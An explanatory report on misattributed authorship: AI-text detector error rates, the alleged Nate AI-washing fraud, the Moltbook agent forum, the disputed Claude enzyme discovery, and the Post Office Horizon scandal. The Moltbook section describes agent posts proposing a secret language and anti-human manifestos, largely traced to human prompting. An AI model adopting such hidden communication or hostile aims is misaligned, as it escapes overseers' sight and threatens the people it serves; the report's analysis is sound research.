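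Pangram's 100% result calls for some caution. It flagged none of 1,000 human novel excerpts as AI-written, but a detector that wrongly flags 0.3% of human texts on average would have about a 5% chance of doing equally well. If 1% of the texts were AI-written, about 77% of that detector's flags would be correct.

An 80,000-word novel contains about 80 excerpts as long as those in the test, so a detector has many chances to make a mistake. If GPTZero wrongly flagged each excerpt with a probability of 0.45%, independently of the others, it would flag at least one in 30% of entirely human novels. A single suspicious passage is therefore poor evidence against a novelist. But isolated errors could not add up to a result like 78%. For that to be a false alarm, the detector would have to wrongly classify something that runs through the whole book, such as the author's style.

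Readers had accused *Shy Girl* before Spero ran the test, so it was also not picked at random from a thousand manuscripts. If half of all books that attract such accusations were AI-written, 99% of the flags in the first example would be right. But that figure assumes the detector's errors are independent of readers' suspicions. A human writer whose style resembles a chatbot's could attract both the accusation and the flag for the same reason, and the flag would then add less evidence than it seems to.

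Universities test so many papers that even a low error rate means many students are wrongly accused. When Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI detector in 2023, it said students had submitted 75,000 papers the year before, so a 1% false positive rate could have meant about 750 false accusations.

In 2023, Louise Stivers, a political science student at the University of California, Davis, wrote a paper that Turnitin's AI detector flagged. Her professor referred her to the university's conduct office, which opened an investigation. The university eventually cleared her, but she told Rolling Stone that she would still have to report the investigation when she applied to law schools.

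### Can readers tell?

Most readers can't reliably recognise AI text without help. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Brian Porter and Édouard Machery showed people poems by well-known poets and imitations by ChatGPT. The participants were right about 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

Experience with chatbots makes a large difference to how well people recognize AI writing. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired people to judge whether AI had written each of 300 non-fiction articles. Those who seldom used chatbots did little better than chance. The majority vote of five people who often used them for writing was wrong about only one article, even though some of the AI articles had been paraphrased or humanized. These five noticed stock vocabulary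 and subtler features, such as how formal or original the text was.

This could explain why readers on Reddit suspected *Shy Girl* when professional editors, who know novels well but may have read little by chatbots, apparently did not. It does not show that the Reddit users were right, though. The five annotators worked separately on short articles, whereas people in an online thread read each other's accusations before making up their minds. Anyone can also claim to have read a lot of ChatGPT's fiction, and a reader who wrongly accuses a human author of using AI rarely learns of the mistake.

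### Drafts and keystrokes as proof

Plagiarism Today advises authors to write in software that saves a document's history, back up their notes, and disclose any AI use. An accused writer can then show how the text developed over weeks, including false starts and deleted scenes. Some programs also record each keystroke, so a teacher or editor can replay the writing and see which passages were added all at once.

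These records show how words entered a document, but not where they came from. A person can read a chatbot's answer on a phone and type it out by hand. Some programs type text automatically, with pauses and corrections, and a patient cheat can ask a chatbot for several rough drafts. A keystroke record also wouldn't reveal that the plot came from a conversation with an AI. Conversely, a large pasted block may be a paragraph the writer composed in another file.

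Missing records are even harder to interpret. Take the earlier example, in which 1% of manuscripts are AI-written and about half the flags are wrong. Suppose that 90% of honest authors can produce a convincing history, and 30% of those who used AI can fake one. Among flagged authors with a history, the share who used AI falls from 49% to 24%. Among those without one, it rises to 87%. But if only half of honest authors keep a history, the share among those without one is 57%, which is too weak to justify ending a career. These percentages are invented, but in any such test, a missing history is weaker evidence of AI use when fewer honest authors keep one.

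The best test of Ballard's account would be a reliably dated copy of the manuscript from before the editor worked on it. If the passages that Pangram flagged were missing from that copy, her account would be much more plausible, though she could still have known what the editor was doing. If they were already there, her account would be doubtful. Keystroke records would matter less in her case, since she says that someone else introduced the AI text.

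Falade's agents said they could not authenticate how his manuscript had evolved. Drafts can reduce that kind of doubt. His chatbot history might also help by showing whether he asked for facts about police procedure or for finished chapters, but it would cover only the accounts he chose to reveal. Signed records and watermarks are meant to avoid some of these difficulties by attaching evidence of origin to the text itself.

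### What the detector makers reply

Detector makers object that their critics keep citing obsolete tools, and Jabarian and Imas largely agree. They say the earlier independent studies are out of date and focus on antiquated techniques, and their own results support Pangram's claim that false positives can be very rare. Turnitin's defence is that it deliberately lets about 15% of AI text through to keep false positives below 1%. It also warns teachers not to punish a student based on its score alone.

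The first reply is persuasive about the best current detectors, at least for long texts, but it is harder to assess for people writing today. Jabarian and Imas could be sure their human passages were human only because all of them predated 2020. Since then, many people have read a lot of AI text and may have picked up some of its habits. Researchers who want to test a detector on these people's writing have no equally simple way to know which texts are human.

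Turnitin's warning puts the responsibility on teachers, who may have little other evidence. KERA quotes the publishing expert Jane Friedman, who has yet to see a process for checking manuscripts that everyone would accept. She expects publishers to combine software with human judgment and closer relationships with authors. That would probably help established writers more than debut authors, because an editor who has worked with someone for ten years has seen their earlier drafts.

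A detector's maker also has trouble learning about wrong flags. *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that editors are using imperfect detectors to weed out submissions, and that writers who say they are innocent are left wondering what triggered the software. If an editor rejects a flagged manuscript with a standard letter, the author doesn't know there is anything to dispute, so the editor counts the flag as a success and the maker hears no complaint.

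Jabarian and Imas recommend routine public audits, like the stress tests regulators apply to banks. A publisher could run a small version by mixing manuscripts known to be written by humans into its submissions and counting how many the detector flags. This would expose errors without waiting for a wrongly accused author to prove one.

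## Credit given to AI: Nate, Moltbook and an enzyme discovery

Ballard and Falade lost book deals because people suspected a machine of doing their work. People also make the opposite mistake and credit a machine with work that humans did. It draws few complaints because it usually begins with something that went well, and whoever built the machine has little reason to correct it.

### Nate

Albert Saniger founded Nate, a shopping app, in 2018. A user who found sneakers on any shop's website could tap "buy" in the app, and AI would supposedly pick the size, enter the payment and delivery details, and confirm the order. Leiva (2025), a lawyer who handles commercial disputes, writes that Saniger marketed the app as working "like magic".

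On 9 April 2025, the US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (2025) that it had charged Saniger with defrauding investors. According to the indictment, he told investors that Nate was "able to transact online without human intervention" and that the AI failed only in "edge cases", but prosecutors allege that the app's true automation rate was "effectively zero percent". Saniger had acquired AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but it could never complete purchases consistently.

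Instead, hundreds of contractors at a call centre in the Philippines allegedly placed the orders by hand. After a deadly tropical storm hit the country in October 2021, Nate set up a second call centre in Romania, according to CBS News's *Former nate CEO who used human workers instead of AI*. That autumn Saniger also had engineers write bots to handle some purchases, although he had repeatedly claimed that Nate did not use "dumb bots". The orders the bots handled were therefore allegedly not the work of the AI he had advertised either.

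Nate raised more than $40 million, or about $42 million according to the law firm DLA Piper's *DOJ and SEC send warning on “AI washing”* (2025). "AI washing" means exaggerating what a company's AI can do. Saniger faces one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each carrying up to 20 years in prison. The Securities and Exchange Commission has also filed a parallel civil case. These are accusations, and no plea, trial or verdict seems to have been reported since.

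Many legitimate AI products have people step in when the software fails, so an investor needs to know how often that happens. CBS News reports that Saniger pitched a product capable of 10,000 transactions a day. Suppose a contractor needs five minutes for each order. If the AI fails on 2% of orders, people have to work about 17 hours a day. If it fails on all of them, they have to work 833 hours, or more than 100 full shifts, and ten times as many orders would take more than 1,000 shifts. A customer would see no difference, but only the company with the 2% failure rate could grow cheaply.

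Nate had a dashboard that displayed its automation rate. According to the indictment, Saniger restricted access to it and told employees to keep the rate secret, calling the data a trade secret. Customers didn't expose the fault either, because a contractor completed the order whenever the AI failed.

### Moltbook

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a Reddit-style forum for AI agents only. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days. In some of their posts, agents debated whether they were conscious, founded a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism, or declared humanity obsolete. Other posts appeared to propose a secret language. Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity", and the price of a related cryptocurrency rose by 1,800%.

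This excitement and alarm rested largely on screenshots and on the belief that people could not post. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, collects the evidence against both. The security company Wiz found that Moltbook left its database unsecured, and that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have. The news site 404 Media found that the same flaw let people post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about AI, traced several of the most viral screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that never existed on Moltbook.

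People could also shape posts without breaking in. An owner could tell an agent what to write, or write its settings and let it post on its own. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the settings files, in which owners specify an agent's beliefs, personality and rules for posting. An agent that posts about its own consciousness without anyone directing it at the time may therefore still be following its owner's instructions.

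Li tried to separate the agents that ran alone from those that people were prompting, using only the times of their posts. The agents ran on software called OpenClaw, which wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, to read the site and decide whether to post. A person can prompt an agent at any moment, which should make its timing less regular. Li measured this with:

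**Coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap**

An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours has a coefficient below 0.2. An agent with gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 17 and 1 hours has the same four-hour average but a coefficient above 1.6.

The data covered 55,932 agents over fourteen days, but only the 9,838 that had posted at least five times could be classified. Li counted agents with coefficients below 0.5 as autonomous and those with coefficients above 1 as human-influenced. This classified 15.3% of the 9,838 as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, and left 29.9% unclear.

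Li also traced six viral themes to the first agent that posted about each. The security breach provided a second test, because it took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours and forced owners to reconnect their agents by hand. If a theme depended on people's prompting, its share of posts should fall after the restart.

| Theme | First poster's timing | Fall in share after restart | Li's conclusion |
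|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human origin |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human origin |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human origin |
| Anti-human manifestos | Unclear | 7.2-fold | Human origin |
| Posts about "my human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site |
| Secret language | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

The site's own instructions to agents suggested sharing "something you helped your human with today", which explains the fifth theme.

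### How far the Moltbook numbers can be trusted

None of the six themes came from an agent with clearly regular timing, but irregular timing does not always mean that a person was involved. An agent that wakes every four hours has six sessions a day. The median agent that Li classed as autonomous posted 11.3 times a day, so many agents must have woken more often than every four hours or posted several times per session. An agent that writes three posts in quick succession every four hours has a coefficient of about 1.4, so Li's method would classify it as human-influenced even if its owner never intervened.

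Agents may also discard drafts. One that answered questions for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) said it never posted most of what it drafted. An agent that posts at random in fewer than three-quarters of its sessions would tend to fall into Li's unclear group. Conversely, an agent would look autonomous if its owner had it post advertisements on a fixed schedule.

Li's main check on the method is that 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li explains that attentive owners reconnected their agents first. But to explain why 47.9% of agents looked autonomous over the following three days, Li writes that agents on automatic schedules resumed before the human operators did. The figures cover different periods and could both be right, but the explanations conflict. The outage alone could also have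 produced irregular timing. An agent with twenty gaps of four hours and one of 44 hours has a coefficient of about 1.4, if the calculation includes the long gap.

Two other checks failed to support the method. Neither promotional wording in the posts nor the characteristics of the owners' Twitter accounts were significantly associated with timing. Li takes this to mean that each measure reflects a different aspect of human involvement, but the result would be the same if timing mostly reflected something other than human involvement.

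The declines after the restart are also ambiguous. Posts about "my human" fell further than posts about Crustafarianism, and Li attributes this to a disruption of the site's automatic suggestions, not to absent owners. Interest in Crustafarianism, a joke religion, may also have faded within a week. Li argues that the first consciousness post, which discussed error correction in quantum computing and neuroscience, reads like careful human writing, but a chatbot could easily have written it.

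The 54.8% is a rough estimate at best. The Network Contagion Research Institute analysed about 47,000 posts from the first three days and judged attribution on the site "fundamentally ambiguous", which still seems right for most individual posts. The case against the early alarm holds without the percentages, because people could post as agents and some of the most alarming screenshots were fake or came from marketers.

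The same uncertainty about authorship affects research on how agents behave. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), a study of Moltbook posts about agents' identity, did not verify that the accounts were non-human and had no human forum for comparison. It therefore limits its findings to text that looks agent-like, whoever produced it. Li also describes a much duller site than the one in the screenshots. When one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated about 1% of the time, compared with 20% to 30% in human social networks.

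### The enzyme discovery

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched a DNA database for 21 hours and found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic wrote in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had "autonomously discovered" the system with "only high-level direction from our scientists".

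The system, which Anthropic calls ART, combines a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that writes DNA from an RNA template) with a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme, but Anthropic presented the combination as new. Its layout resembles that of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind the best-known gene-editing tool. Nobody knows what ART does, and no experiment has shown that it can edit genes.

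Some press coverage also credited Claude, although several outlets reported scientists' doubts. The summary of Bassi's *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (2026), in Smithsonian magazine, calls the work a major advance because the AI did it "mostly on its own".

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed this. He told The New York Times that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026). The team had not published its findings but had shared some with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on that material.

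Anthropic replied that it knew of no previously published work describing ART, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team has no access to them.

In October, Mestre told CNN that the two groups had made "essentially the same finding". According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), he did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and said he could not show that it had. He thought it more plausible that the search had relied on far more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies. Anthropic did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

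### Who did what in the search

Anthropic's accounts differ on how much people contributed. According to the announcement, the scientists contributed only the initial prompt and the laboratory work. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote that the discovery was "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude". The technical report, as Bot Mutiny describes it, divides the work into two phases. In the first, the agents searched without human intervention and delivered written reports to human reviewers. In the second, the human authors directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code.

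The agents did most of the sifting. They collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, picked out 3,500 candidate systems, and wrote reports on 20 of them. But people decided where to look. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (2026) that they chose this enzyme family as their test case, and that in bacteria such enzymes often have a partner protein and RNA encoded nearby. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. He described systems like this as good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field".

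Yoon and colleagues report that session transcripts show Claude recognising the unusual repeats by reading the DNA directly. They link this to internal signals in the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. If so, Claude noticed the repeats itself, and it could have done so without Mestre's drafts, because a long row of repeats is conspicuous to anyone who looks at the sequence. That makes an independent discovery plausible, but outsiders cannot inspect the training data to confirm Anthropic's denial. The initial prompt also matters, because an instruction to look for anything odd near these enzymes would leave much more to Claude than one that mentioned repeats.

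Even if Claude worked alone, Mestre could also be right that he was first. Anthropic's reply was about published work, and his was unpublished. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told The New York Times that "many of us know about these systems", which makes it more likely that several groups would find the same pattern. Dated drafts could establish when the Copenhagen team found it. Mestre kept some of his drafts on a private Claude account, so Anthropic's servers may hold copies.

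Other biologists objected to the word "discovery". *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, describes a viral post arguing that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the cluster does.

Anthropic's scientists posted a preprint on 11 October, but outside scientists had not reviewed it when Recul wrote about the dispute five days later. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026), Anthropic's announcement, last modified on 28 October, still describes the function as unknown. No outsider has been able to compare the two groups' evidence.

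### What each error distorts

In Nate's case, the alleged error distorted investment by drawing money into a company whose costs would have risen with every order. The acting US attorney, Matthew Podolsky, said such deception diverts capital from legitimate startups and "makes investors skeptical of real breakthroughs". The skepticism is harder to show, but an investor who has paid for AI that didn't exist may well ask more of the next founder, even an honest one. An auditor could have caught the problem early by watching how a sample of orders were processed.

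Moltbook offers no such test. Of the 447,043 comments in Li's data, 39% had no author's name attached, so nobody can reconstruct who was behind them. If a person dictated a hostile manifesto, it reveals little about how agents behave when left alone, although it shows that the model will write one on request. A developer who mistook it for spontaneous behaviour might retrain the model when the urgent need was to fix the site's security. Exposing the fakes is also risky, because people who remember Moltbook as a hoax may dismiss a real report of agents behaving badly.

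Scientific credit is easier to divide than blame for a manifesto, because Claude, Anthropic's scientists and the Copenhagen team could all deserve some. But other laboratories will use the story to decide how to work. If expert direction mattered more than Anthropic's announcement suggests, a laboratory that buys the agents but does without the experts will be disappointed, and may blame the model. Mestre has already said that he is giving up Claude over the dispute, even though Anthropic denies having used his conversations.

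## Software errors blamed on branch managers: the Post Office Horizon system

Horizon is ordinary accounting software, not AI. The Post Office began installing it in branches across the United Kingdom in 1999, and it keeps a running total of sales, payments and deliveries of cash. This report includes the case because a court and a public inquiry could compel the people involved to hand over documents, which nobody has been able to do in the dispute over Anthropic's enzyme. Those documents show how errors in the software led to debts, dismissals and prison sentences for the people who used it.

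Subpostmasters run most branches. They are self-employed managers who work under contract to the Post Office and often have a village shop on the same premises. The technology company Fujitsu supplied and maintained Horizon.

### How a repeated entry became a shortfall

At the end of each accounting period, usually about a month, the manager counted the cash in the branch and compared it with the amount Horizon expected:

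**Apparent shortfall = (opening cash + cash recorded in − cash recorded out) − cash counted**

If Horizon recorded money coming in that never arrived, the result looked exactly as if someone had taken that amount from the till.

The Dalmellington bug, named after a branch in Ayrshire, made a branch appear short of money when none was missing. The High Court examined it in the Horizon Issues judgment (2019), which decided whether the software was reliable in a case brought by 555 managers. In October 2015 the Dalmellington branch sent £8,000 in a sealed pouch to an outreach branch, a part-time counter for a smaller community. The manager scanned the pouch's barcode on arrival and pressed Enter. The screen should then have closed, but it stayed open, and each further press of Enter recorded the same pouch again. Horizon recorded four deliveries worth £32,000, but the till had received only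 £8,000, so the accounts showed a £24,000 shortfall.

The manager reported the problem. A Fujitsu engineer thought the fault had probably happened before, but could find no record of anyone reporting it to the company. A wider search then found 112 cases at 88 branches over five years.

In 108 of the 112 cases, someone had already corrected the accounts. The Post Office relied heavily on such corrections in court, and they worked fairly well for this bug because the main branch's records showed only £8,000 leaving. But correcting a branch's figures did not fix the software, and some bugs left no second record to check the figures against.

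IT experts for both sides agreed that they had seen strong evidence of 12 to 29 bugs that caused lasting discrepancies in branch accounts. The judge, Peter Fraser, found that the original version of Horizon, in use until 2010, was "not remotely robust". He called the Post Office's denials "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat".

### How the shortfall became the manager's debt

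The standard contract made managers responsible for losses caused by their own "negligence, carelessness or error" and for any losses caused by their assistants, but not for losses caused by software faults. In practice, the Post Office treated an unexplained shortfall as proof that the manager had been careless or dishonest, and demanded the money. In March 2019 the High Court ruled that the contract required the Post Office to investigate shortfalls fairly before trying to recover them.

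Horizon gave branch managers no on-screen option to dispute a shortfall. To start a new accounting period, they had to declare that the old one balanced. They could cover a shortfall with their own money or accept it as a debt to be settled later. Some who could neither pay nor explain the gap declared cash they did not have. That is false accounting, a criminal offence, so prosecutors could charge them with something they had actually done.

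A manager who wanted to dispute a shortfall had to phone a helpline. Jo Hamilton, who ran a branch in Hampshire, has said that a £2,000 shortfall doubled when she followed the helpline's instructions. Many managers say the helpline told them that nobody else was having such problems. Lee Castleton, in Bridlington, called 91 times about his shortfalls, but the Post Office sued him anyway. He could not afford a lawyer, and in 2007 a judge concluded that the shortfalls were real and that Horizon had been working properly in all material respects. Castleton owed £321,000 for the Post Office's costs and went bankrupt.

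Alan Bates, who later led the 555 claimants, refused to accept his shortfalls as a debt, and the Post Office ended his contract. According to *Post Office Group Litigation*, a list of passages from the March 2019 judgment, he was expressly challenging Horizon's accuracy at the time and believes this was why his contract was ended. The Post Office drew up the list for its unsuccessful application to have the judge removed for bias.

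Fujitsu's support team could insert transactions into a branch's accounts remotely, and in the original Horizon they could make those entries appear to come from the branch. The Post Office insisted for years that nobody outside a branch could alter its accounts, which implied that every entry came from the manager or the staff. Richard Roll, a former member of the support team, said on television in 2015 that remote changes were possible, but the Post Office did not fully concede the point until the group action. The judge did not need to find that remote changes had caused many of the shortfalls, because the possibility of such changes meant that a branch's records could not prove who had made an entry.

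### What people knew in 2010

The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) places most incidents of another bug, the receipts and payments mismatch, between August and October 2010. If a manager took certain steps when closing the accounts, a discrepancy disappeared from the branch's screen but remained in the Post Office's central records. The manager would believe the branch had balanced when the Post Office's figures showed it had not.

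Staff from the Post Office and Fujitsu met that autumn to decide what to do. They recorded in a note, which the High Court examined, that the bug had affected about 40 branches and £20,000. The Post Office later gave the number of branches as 62. The staff worried that branches would lose confidence in Horizon if the bug became widely known, and that it could affect court cases in which managers disputed the data. They considered having Fujitsu write a correcting entry into each branch's accounts, but warned that this could raise questions about tampering, and that changing the data without telling the branch might have "moral implications". They recommended correcting the central accounts instead.

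Seema Misra stood trial that October, accused of stealing £74,000 from her branch in West Byfleet, Surrey. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer who had written a paper in late September about the mismatch bug, gave evidence for the prosecution and did not mention it. The bug can't have caused her shortfall, because auditors found the shortfall in 2008 and the bug existed only in the 2010 version of Horizon. But the jury had to decide whether to trust Horizon, and Fujitsu had just found that the new version could lose track of money.

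Misra's defence did learn of an older bug, called Callendar Square after a branch in Falkirk. When it occurred, the terminals in a branch stopped sharing their records properly, and Horizon could count a transfer between two tills twice. In early 2006 a Fujitsu engineer wrote that it had "been around for years" and affected several branches most weeks. *First Witness statement of Torstein Olav Godeseth*, prepared for the Post Office in the group action, quotes the defence's expert as saying he learned of the bug "extremely close to" the original trial date. The Post Office replied that the bug had not affected Misra's branch. That may be correct, but it meant she had to find a bug that had affected her branch, in a system only her opponents could inspect.

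The jury convicted her, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. She was pregnant at the time. A Post Office lawyer celebrated in an email, hoping the case would "dissuade other defendants from jumping on the Horizon bashing bandwagon".

In July 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office, Simon Clarke, concluded that Jenkins had breached his duty as an expert by not disclosing bugs he knew about. Jenkins later told the inquiry that nobody had properly explained the duties of an expert witness to him. The Post Office stopped using him as a witness, but it did not tell Misra why. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

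### Where the correction loop broke

Many faults never reached anyone who could repair them, because managers were afraid to report them or blamed themselves. Some covered small shortfalls with their own money month after month. Each payment made the accounts balance, which hid the error.

The Post Office and Fujitsu depended on these managers to find bugs in Horizon. Jason Coyne, the IT expert for the 555 managers, studied Fujitsu's tickets for individual faults. Coyne (2019) found that bugs had gone undetected for long periods, and that the Post Office often learned of one only when a manager reported a problem. He also found that the Post Office had suspended investigations into bugs known to cause discrepancies because managers, whom it might prosecute, had not reported shortfalls.

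A manager's report could also reach the right organisation without leading to a fix. In 2011 and 2012, old entries in a holding account reappeared in the books of 14 branches, leaving one of them almost £9,800 short. That branch's manager reported the problem in 2012. The Post Office could not find the cause and wrote the money off. This was fair to the manager, but the bug remained until Fujitsu traced it in 2013.

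In most disputed cases, though, the Post Office concluded that the manager had made a mistake or stolen the money. The share of reported faults wrongly blamed on people, m in the correction loop formula, was close to 1. The managers were also in a moral crumple zone, because they answered for accounts they could only partly control.

The convictions then made it harder to dispute that the managers were to blame. A court that trusted Horizon would convict a manager whose accounts did not balance, and the Post Office could tell the next court that earlier challenges to Horizon had failed. Most courts had relied on the same data and the same witnesses' assurances, although it sounded as if many had tested the system. A hundred convictions could therefore add almost no evidence that Horizon was reliable beyond what the first had provided.

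Guilty pleas were even weaker evidence. The Post Office charged Jo Hamilton with stealing £36,000, although its own investigator had found no evidence of theft. It dropped the theft charge when she pleaded guilty to false accounting, on condition that she repaid the money and did not blame Horizon. As a result, a later search of the court records for complaints about the software would not have found hers.

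Past convictions also made it harder for the Post Office to admit a fault. In August 2010 a Post Office manager, Rod Ismay, wrote a report defending Horizon. He argued against commissioning an independent review, but his objections were strong reasons to hold one. He warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any review in court, that any sign it doubted its own system would halt all its prosecutions, and that people already in prison might appeal.

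The rise in convictions should itself have been a warning. Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office's prosecution rampage* gives an average of six managers or staff convicted a year between 1991 and the year before Horizon arrived. The Law Gazette gives more than 900 convictions of managers between 1999 and 2015, or over 50 a year. The two counts may not cover exactly the same people or prosecutors, but a roughly ninefold rise is too large to dismiss for that reason. Someone who already trusted Horizon could attribute the rise to thefts that paper accounts had hidden. Testing that explanation would have meant tracing the missing money, and in many cases the Post Office never showed that a manager had received any of it.

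### The convictions and the harm

The Post Office brought more than 700 of these prosecutions itself, so in those cases it was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor. Other bodies, including the Crown Prosecution Service and Scotland's public prosecutors, brought the rest. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* reports that about 1,000 people were wrongfully prosecuted.

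Courts were slow to overturn the convictions. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 in April 2021, but by January 2024 the total had reached only 93. That month a television drama, *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, caused a public outcry, and in May Parliament passed an Act that quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland all at once. The Scottish Parliament passed its own Act soon afterwards. The government admitted that the Westminster Act would probably clear some people who really had stolen. By then, reviewing every case separately would have taken years, and the Post Office's handling of the evidence had made it hard to tell the guilty from the innocent, so anyone who had stolen could now blame the software.

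Far more people lost money or their livelihood than went to court. Scottish Legal News' *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal* reports that more than 10,000 are seeking redress. The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's final report (2025) describes harms including bankruptcy, illness, broken marriages and families whose neighbours shunned them. The inquiry found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. At least 59 contemplated suicide, and ten of them attempted it.

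Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the inquiry, concluded that some senior people at the Post Office knew, or at least should have known, that the original Horizon could make errors. The Morning Star's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2025) quotes him as saying that the organisation still "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

### The presumption that computers work properly

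In England and Wales, courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a call for evidence on whether to change this rule, explains that if the defence can show that the software may have been faulty, whoever relies on its output must prove that it was working.

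Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors who used computer records as evidence to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any malfunction had not affected the records' accuracy. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended repealing the section. The repeal took effect in 2000, as Horizon was spreading through the branches. The Post Office had supported the repeal. One of its lawyers, responding to the Commission's 1995 consultation, called the rule "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint", according to Computer Weekly.

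It is harder to say how much the presumption contributed to the convictions. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says its author, a journalist, knows of no case in which anyone quoted the presumption against a branch manager. Its effect may have been less direct, since a prosecutor who expects no challenge to the software has little reason to check it, and a defence lawyer who expects a challenge to fail may advise a client to plead guilty.

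Keeping section 69 would not necessarily have protected defendants. Long after its repeal, Fujitsu employees continued to sign witness statements that borrowed its wording, declaring that the system had been operating properly at all material times or that any fault had not affected the information. Because a supplier can pass such a test with a standard paragraph, the test does not protect defendants unless they can also see the fault records.

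### The attempt to change it

In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti and other members of the House of Lords proposed an amendment that would in effect have restored section 69. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records the response of the justice minister, Baroness Levitt, who accepted that the presumption "can create an enormous obstacle for defendants" but feared that such a broad change would bring the criminal courts "to a standstill". Prosecutors use computer evidence every day, including text messages, medical records and printouts from the vehicle licensing agency. If they had to prove that every phone and database worked, defendants could delay even cases where nobody seriously doubted the records. She saw a better case for a narrower rule covering convictions that rest solely or mainly on computer evidence.

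The Ministry of Justice had already suggested another way to narrow the rule. It would apply to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of plagiarism detectors, but not to material that a device merely captures, such as emails and photographs. Most routine cases would then fall outside the rule. The ministry would also exclude breathalyser readings, which doesn't fit this distinction because a device has to calculate them. That exclusion makes more sense as a way to avoid delaying drink-driving cases.

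Chakrabarti returned in March with a softer version, under which courts could still admit computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge, but would have to be reasonably satisfied that any other computer evidence was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the managers for years, read out examples from a letter Levitt had sent him. According to Parallel Parliament's record, he said that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, that Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and that these countries' criminal processes "have not ground to a halt". That answers the claim that any stricter rule must be unworkable, although the descriptions are too short to show how closely judges in those countries check the software.

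In the same debate, reported by Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron raised a more awkward question for both sides when she asked how someone accused because of a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system. The March amendment left this to rules of court. Yet Misra's lawyers challenged Horizon at her trial and still lost, which suggests that access matters at least as much as the burden of proof.

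Liberal Democrat and Conservative spokespeople both favoured removing the presumption, but Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after Levitt offered to address the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) included an item on evidence from computers, but the item's stated aim was to encourage compliance with the "existing statutory conditions for admissibility". The next set of changes, the Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), did not change the part on hearsay, where that item belonged. The presumption seems not to have changed since, so in late 2026 English courts still start by presuming that the computer was right.

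Before Horizon, some branches used a program called Capture, which came on floppy disks and ran on separate computers. Lord Beamish, another campaigner, told the Lords in March that the Post Office was opposing the first Capture appeal, brought on behalf of a manager who had since died. He said that when he first raised the problem, the Post Office claimed to have no information about the program.

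### Where AI would fit

The ministry wants any reform to cover AI as well as accounting software. Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025) argue in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* that neither section 69 nor the presumption is suited to this wider scope. Both date from a time when computers mainly stored records and printed documents. Police and prosecutors now also use systems that estimate probabilities, for example to identify a suspect from a face, and generative AI that drafts witness statements and crime reports. Lawal and colleagues propose three levels of scrutiny for different kinds of software evidence, and would put the burden of proof on the prosecution.

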